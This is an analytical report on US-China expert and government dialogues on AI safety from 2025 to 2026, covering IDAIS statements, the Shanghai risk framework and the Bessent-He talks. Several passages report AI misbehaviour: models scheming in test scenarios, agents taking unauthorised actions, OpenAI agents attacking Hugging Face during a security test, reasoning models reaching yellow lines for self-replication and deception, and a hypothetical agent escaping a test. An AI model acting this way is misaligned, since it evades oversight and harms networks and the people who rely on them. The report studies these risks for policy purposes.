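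The results without nudges are evidence of a propensity to scheme, because nobody had pushed the models to do it. But they don't show how often models would scheme in ordinary use, because researchers design these scenarios to make bad behaviour possible and tempting. Malo Bourgon, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is very worried about AI, acknowledged to Canadian MPs that the observed plotting had all taken place in test environments and often looked silly, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. He was concerned about what more intelligent systems would do.

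The Shanghai wording is defensible if "propensity" means a tendency that appears under some test conditions. It would be too strong as a claim about how most AI systems behaved in everyday use in July 2025.

Later evidence supports the scientists. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models (Dong 2026, *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*). These agents were also in controlled tests and caused no known harm. But the tests were cybersecurity evaluations, so the testers were probably measuring hacking skill, not trying to tempt the agents to disobey.

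### Who signed

The statement has 32 signatories. The table groups them by the location of the main employer that IDAIS lists for each, and counts the Forum's staff separately.

| Employer's location | Signatories | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| China | 14 | Tsinghua, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan, CAICT, StepFun, RealAI, Concordia AI |
| United States | 6 | Berkeley, Johns Hopkins, MIT, Anthropic, Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI |
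| Safe AI Forum | 3 | The Forum itself |
| Canada | 2 | Toronto, Montréal |
| Britain | 2 | Oxford, Cambridge |
| Switzerland | 1 | ETH Zurich |
| None listed | 4 | Fu Ying, Dan Baer, Benjamin Prud'homme, Maria Eitel |

Few of the signatories worked for companies that build frontier models. On the American side, Sam Bowman was on Anthropic's technical staff, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Nobody signed as an employee of OpenAI, Google or Meta. The signatories from Chinese companies were Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the model developer StepFun, and Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI.

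Nobody from DeepSeek, Zhipu AI or ByteDance signed the Shanghai statement. The chief executive of Zhipu, a major Chinese developer, had signed in Beijing, as had ByteDance's head of research, and Zhipu's chief scientist had signed in Venice. R1 had made Chinese companies more important to any agreement on frontier AI, but people from fewer of the leading ones signed this statement than the Beijing one. After the meeting, the scientists presented the statement to executives from Chinese technology companies. IDAIS doesn't name the executives, so some could have come from DeepSeek.

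None of the signatories is listed as a serving US official. Zhou Bowen attended but is not on the list, so an American official may have done the same. The Chinese signatories had a closer link to government through Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT, a state think tank that tests AI models, drafts standards and advises on policy. No one from the nearest American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed.

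### Access to officials

After finishing the statement, the scientists took it to senior Chinese officials as well as to the executives. Hinton also had two meetings that the Chinese authorities publicised. Before the World AI Conference, Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, met Hinton, Yao, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, who had led the American side in the CPIFA video dialogue that February. Chen is on the Politburo, whose 24 members are the country's most senior officials. During the conference, Hinton met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology.

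The readouts are bland. Chen said that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", and Long said that China attached great importance to both. Hinton told Long that AI "must remain under human control". Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the extreme risks he discussed publicly that week, but the readouts contain no record of which dangers the officials discussed. The meetings also helped China present itself as a host for global AI governance, so they are better evidence that officials wanted to be seen with Hinton than that they accepted his arguments.

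IDAIS reports no comparable reception in Washington. American officials may not have refused one, since the dialogues have taken place in Britain, China and Italy but never in the United States, where such a visit would be easiest to arrange. Still, the scientists presented their findings to senior Chinese officials and apparently not to senior American ones. Zhang has said that many governments, including China's, used IDAIS statements as a reference when making policy, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). But he co-founded the series and gave no example.

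### Looking for common ground in documents

Saad Siddiqui, a Forum researcher, also looked for topics on which the two governments might agree. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. They read each line by line and labelled passages by the risk or governance method discussed, which gave them 430 quotations. Two authors then separately rated the overlap between the countries on each topic and discussed their ratings to settle disagreements.

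| Overlap | Risks | Governance methods |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users, unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety, convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Weak robustness, bias, unexplainable decisions, dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, limits on computing power or data, pilot schemes |

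The two sides agreed most on ordinary product quality. On dangerous capabilities, they often used similar words for different tests. CAICT checked whether models would give out information about hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. Biden's executive order on AI focused on how much a model would add to what a would-be weapon maker could already find online. A model that repeats a textbook passage on toxic chemicals might fail the Chinese test but add almost nothing by the American measure.

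Siddiqui and colleagues found some concern in Chinese documents about AI systems that copy themselves or evade oversight, but far more in American ones. That makes it more notable that fourteen people at Chinese institutions signed the Shanghai statement about this danger, which official Chinese documents had barely covered a year earlier.

The study recommends that the two governments discuss model testing and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors. It suggests separate technical talks on the safety of commercial products and proposes that IDAIS scientists discuss how AI could help with safety work.

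Its main weakness is its date. The team collected the documents in April 2024 and finished the analysis that June, before President Trump revoked the Biden order on which much of the American half depends. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 come from executive-branch documents. The authors acknowledge the problem and argue that some American interests, such as setting technical standards, persist across administrations. That may be true, but the table shows the US government's positions in 2024.

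Nearly half of the Chinese quotations also come from companies, so in places the study compares American government policy with Chinese corporate policy. The study treats theft of a model's trained parameters as a main way for non-state actors to obtain the model. But seven months after the analysis ended, DeepSeek released R1's parameters publicly, so anyone could obtain them without theft.

### London, 2026

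The Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth dialogue at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Yao, Bengio, Zhang and Russell signed the new statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The statement focused on people who would use AI for cyberattacks or to make biological weapons, rather than on deceptive AI as before.

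The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), predicts that non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It reports that frontier models can already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks had ruled out systems able to do serious damage on their own. The London statement suggests that some models were at or near that point, but it never mentions red lines. It calls on governments and developers to set thresholds that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delayed release, and to write those thresholds into a legal compact rather than rely on voluntary promises. Security experts would get early access to models so they could repair vulnerable software before public release.

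The biological risks are developing more slowly. In two years, frontier models had gone from scoring well below doctoral-level experts to outperforming them at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. By mid-2025 they could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The scientists want countries to coordinate rules that require companies synthesising DNA and other nucleic acids to screen all orders. They also recommend removing the most dangerous biological material from the training data of open-weight models, one of the few precautions available for such models. They concede that this will slow the spread of dangerous knowledge but not stop it.

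Misuse by outsiders may be easier for the two governments to discuss than deceptive AI, since neither wants terrorists or criminals to have these tools. Under the statement, the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate. It includes no call for them to stop attacking each other's networks, though six months earlier the Americans and Chinese in the digital economy dialogue had proposed ending such attacks on data centres and critical infrastructure. Loss of control appears near the end, as a later danger for which the cyber threat should serve as a warning.

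The jointly signed text differs between its English and Chinese versions. The English version puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The definitions of "non-state actor" also differ. The English definition covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI, while the Chinese one covers actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm working secretly for a government could therefore be a non-state actor in the English text but not in the Chinese one.

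## Concordia AI and the routes from expert talks to companies and governments

Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing whose staff explain Chinese AI safety work to foreign readers, bring foreign specialists to events in China and help write technical guidance. Unlike Brookings and Tsinghua, it doesn't run a standing dialogue between two delegations. Its *State of AI Safety in China (2025)* covers May 2024 to June 2025. Concordia AI has also counted 12 track two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries.

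Concordia AI hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. In 2024, a Shanghai city official opened the forum, and the speakers included people from China, the United States, Canada, France and Singapore. Unlike the organizers of an off-the-record dialogue, Concordia AI put recordings of the speeches online.

On a panel there, Chris Meserole advised testers to compare what a model can do for a malicious user with what that person could already do using a web search. Meserole had helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua talks and was by then running the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Wei Kai of CAICT, the Chinese state think tank, was on the same panel. CAICT's tests at the time treated information about hazardous chemicals as ordinary illegal content. Meserole's advice could have led CAICT to revise such tests, but there is no evidence that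 it did.

Concordia AI again hosted a safety forum at WAIC in July 2025. It also co-hosted a closed workshop there on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres, one of them CISS. Participants came from companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations on several continents. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Concordia AI's account of the conference describes the participants but gives no conclusions from the workshop.

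### The Shanghai risk framework

Concordia AI's most direct contribution to technical practice in 2025 was the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework advises developers on how to identify severe risks, test for them and respond to the results. It covers seven dangers:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical weapons
- persuasion and manipulation
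- AI research that runs without human control
- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A model that crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a more restricted release. If a model crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed both kinds of line at WAIC in 2024, along with a "45-degree law" under which safety should improve as fast as capability.

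In a companion study, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the laboratory tested 18 leading models. None crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models also stayed below the yellow line for self-replication and strategic deception, but some reasoning models reached it. The results were most concerning for persuasion, where most models could influence people well enough to cross the yellow line.

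The biological and chemical results were less certain. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line, but thought that saying more would require a more detailed analysis of how an attacker would use a model. The reassuring cyber result was out of date by the time of the IDAIS London statement in April 2026.

The framework resembles the risk policies of Western AI companies, and unofficial dialogue may be part of the reason. The IDAIS scientists' Beijing red lines of March 2024 already covered several of the same dangers. Zhou proposed his own red lines four months later, and people from his laboratory took part in the 2025 IDAIS meeting. But Western companies had published their policies, so the Chinese researchers could have read them without meeting anyone. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 came too late to shape the framework, which the laboratory presented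 at WAIC a few days after the scientists met.

Concordia AI's role is easier to establish because its staff co-wrote the framework and contributed to the 18-model study. But this was direct collaboration with a Chinese laboratory, so it doesn't show that talks between American and Chinese delegations had the same effect. The framework is also only guidance, which Chinese companies are free to ignore.

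### CnAISDA and the company commitments

CnAISDA, the coalition that Chinese institutions launched around the Paris summit in February 2025, organised a plenary session on development and safety at WAIC that July. It was the first time a main session of the conference had focused explicitly on AI safety. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre under China's economic planning agency, told the audience that institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support.

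Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned the plenary that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. In the conference's main forum, the computer scientist Zheng Nanning warned that AI might move beyond human control once it managed its own training. Zheng had briefed the Politburo that April, which shows that Chinese leaders can hear from experts without a foreign dialogue. Safety became more prominent at WAIC in 2025, although the number of forums on AI safety and governance rose only from 15 in 2024 to 16.

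The most concrete result of the plenary was a new version of the safety commitments that Chinese companies had first made in December 2024. It keeps the companies' promises to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about how their models work. It broadens the sixth commitment, on frontier safety research, into a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" and assess misuse in high-risk situations. The new version does not define those risks, and it drops the earlier references to AI agents and robots.

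In a new seventh commitment, the companies promised to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. The pledge does not specify which dialogues they should attend or what they should disclose.

DeepSeek was one of the 17 companies that signed the original commitments. Five more then joined: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the network equipment company ZTE, and two security companies, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. DeepSeek therefore appears to be covered by the revised version, though a separate signature on the new pledge would be stronger evidence.

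Outside dialogue may have influenced the seventh commitment. CAICT promotes the commitments, and Wei had taken part in both Concordia AI's 2024 forum and the 2025 IDAIS meeting. But companies including China's Zhipu had already made safety promises at an intergovernmental summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Chinese government was also asking for more international cooperation on AI, so companies had a domestic reason to promise it.

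It is hard to tell whether any of these commitments changed what companies do. CAICT has published summaries of 43 common ways of carrying them out, but Concordia AI found these too generic to reveal much about individual companies. A company could meet the seventh commitment by sending a speaker to a conference, without disclosing anything about its tests.

### From Busan to the New York talks

Official diplomacy took longer to restart. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the areas with good prospects for cooperation. The leaders announced no government talks on AI.

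They did so after Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful models from non-state actors and that talks could begin within four to eight weeks. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, China's ambassador in Washington had suggested a broader aim before the summit, in which the two countries would compete to be safer.

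The talks took about four months to begin. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, according to Caixin's *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry later confirmed the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations. Government experts had already met in Geneva in 2024, so this dialogue was the first only under the trade mechanism.

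By then the American agenda had grown. Bessent expected to discuss both open-weight and closed models, according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026). After the meeting he described the main risks as runaway AI agents and non-state actors, including those operating in cyberspace. He also discussed the recent break-in at Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had attacked during a security test. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the attack and said the AI labs could slow down whenever they wanted, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's report of his CNBC interview.

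Trump and Xi endorsed two results at their Washington summit later that week: a regular AI dialogue, with another exchange planned for November, and an agreement to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The two governments described the agreement in almost the same words but named the technology differently. The White House called it "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred replacement for "artificial intelligence", and said both leaders had agreed to the change, while China's State Council still called it AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

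The incident channel still lacked basic rules in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what a government should do after receiving an alert. Not knowing how to respond could be dangerous. If an American AI agent escaped a test and damaged a Chinese network, a prompt warning might persuade Beijing that the damage was accidental. But Chinese officials would still need a way to decide whether to believe the warning, and the Americans might have to reveal how the agent worked to convince them.

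### What happened in Shenzhen

It is unclear whether the planned November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said their meeting would advance the new dialogue. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account of the summit, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a round of AI talks. It reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and wanted AI to remain under human control.

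Bessent announced a more specific result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also said more narrowly that AI should not launch *major* military operations on its own. The difference matters for a system such as an automated gun that shoots down incoming missiles. The broader rule would require a human to take part each time the gun fired, but the narrower one might not affect it.

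Either version would go further than the Lima understanding, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account includes neither. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the two sides had not explained how the agreement would work. For now, it is safest to treat the reported agreement as an American account of a private conversation. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

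### Did track two prepare the official talks?

The official agenda resembles earlier proposals from unofficial participants, especially those Xiao Qian of CISS published on 12 May 2026, just before Trump arrived in China. She thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrower work on safety testing, scenario exercises, shared terms and ways to communicate about AI incidents. Her list closely follows the work of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Four months later, the governments agreed to set up an incident channel.

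| Unofficial proposal or shared position | Official result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| A way to communicate about AI incidents (Xiao, May 2026) | Both governments agreed to create one |
| Talks on testing methods that work in both countries (digital economy dialogue, October 2025) | Bessent expected an exchange of testing methods |
| Human oversight of AI-enabled weapons (Brookings–Tsinghua) | Bessent reported a related understanding |
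| Red lines that an international body can verify (IDAIS, July 2025) | None announced |
| No cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres (digital economy dialogue) | None announced |

The testing proposal could also have reached the American government directly. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations helps run the digital economy dialogue, and Bessent chose to speak about the coming talks at the committee's event in New York. That doesn't prove he had read its recommendations. Testing is an obvious subject for two countries worried about dangerous models, so officials could have thought of it themselves.

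The incident channel has other plausible origins too. The United States and the Soviet Union set up crisis hotlines during the Cold War, and the September summit sped up work on military crisis communications between the United States and China. American AI executives had been asking the two governments to coordinate safety standards. The Hugging Face attack then gave officials a recent example of an incident they might need to explain to another country.

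More capable AI models and better trade relations explain the timing better than unofficial dialogue does. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had met about twice a year since 2019, yet the governments held only one AI meeting before September 2026. Models became more capable in 2026. In May 2026, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Chinese think tank, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how quickly the risks were growing. Better trade relations also gave Bessent and He a regular meeting to which they could add AI.

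Track two may have had more influence on the content of the talks. It gave officials on both sides proposals that Americans and Chinese had already discussed, which could save time once the leaders wanted an agreement. But the governments have not yet publicly used some of its most relevant work. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams spent years comparing definitions, but the official channel still has not published a definition of an incident.

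### The case against unofficial dialogue

One objection to these talks is that the participants have no authority. A former official can support a limit on military AI in Munich or Dubai, but can't order an army to follow it. Ryan Hass and David Edelman, two American members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, reply that this lack of authority makes the talks useful, because governments can adopt or disown the participants' ideas.

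Their argument works only if the ideas reach officials, and much expert research never does. The American experts may have particular trouble getting access. Colin Kahl, who leads the Brookings delegation, served in the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has put the Treasury in charge of the AI talks rather than the defence and foreign policy officials whom such experts tend to know best.

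Hass and Edelman's reply also makes the claim of influence hard to test, because a government that can disown an unofficial proposal can also adopt it without giving credit. The official announcements of the AI dialogue in September do not mention unofficial talks, but this is weak evidence that the talks had no effect.

The two sides may also want different things from a dialogue. At Concordia AI's 2024 forum, Carnegie president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Xue Lan of Tsinghua acknowledged that their governments may have had different expectations of the Geneva talks. Both men still saw value in expert exchanges outside official channels.

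Open-weight models could cause a similar problem now. Bessent wants to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is hard if anyone can download them, and Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports cooperation on cyberattacks and loss of control, but warns against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models. She also thinks China would refuse to join a system of risk assessments that the United States had designed alone. Experts could look for precautions that both sides accept, such as testing a model for weapons knowledge before its developer releases it. The commercial conflict would remain, because testing does little good unless the developer is prepared to withhold a model that fails.

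Some critics fear that Beijing will use safety talks to seek relief from American chip controls, as Chinese officials reportedly did in Geneva. Including AI in the trade consultations makes such a bargain easier to propose, since He and Bessent also discuss tariffs and rare earths there. So far, there is no public record of such a bargain. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Three days later, Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. This suggests the two governments can discuss safety while arguing over chips, although it doesn't show what Chinese negotiators asked for in private.

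At the 2024 forum, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie suggested another way to judge these exchanges. He put "safety in parallel", in which experts compare good practice and each country improves its own safeguards, before "safety by agreement" between national leaders. The Shanghai framework fits this approach fairly well, since a Chinese laboratory adopted risk thresholds similar to those of Western companies without waiting for a treaty. But parallel safeguards have a serious limit, because each government must still trust the other's developers to respect their own thresholds when a delay would make them fall behind competitors.
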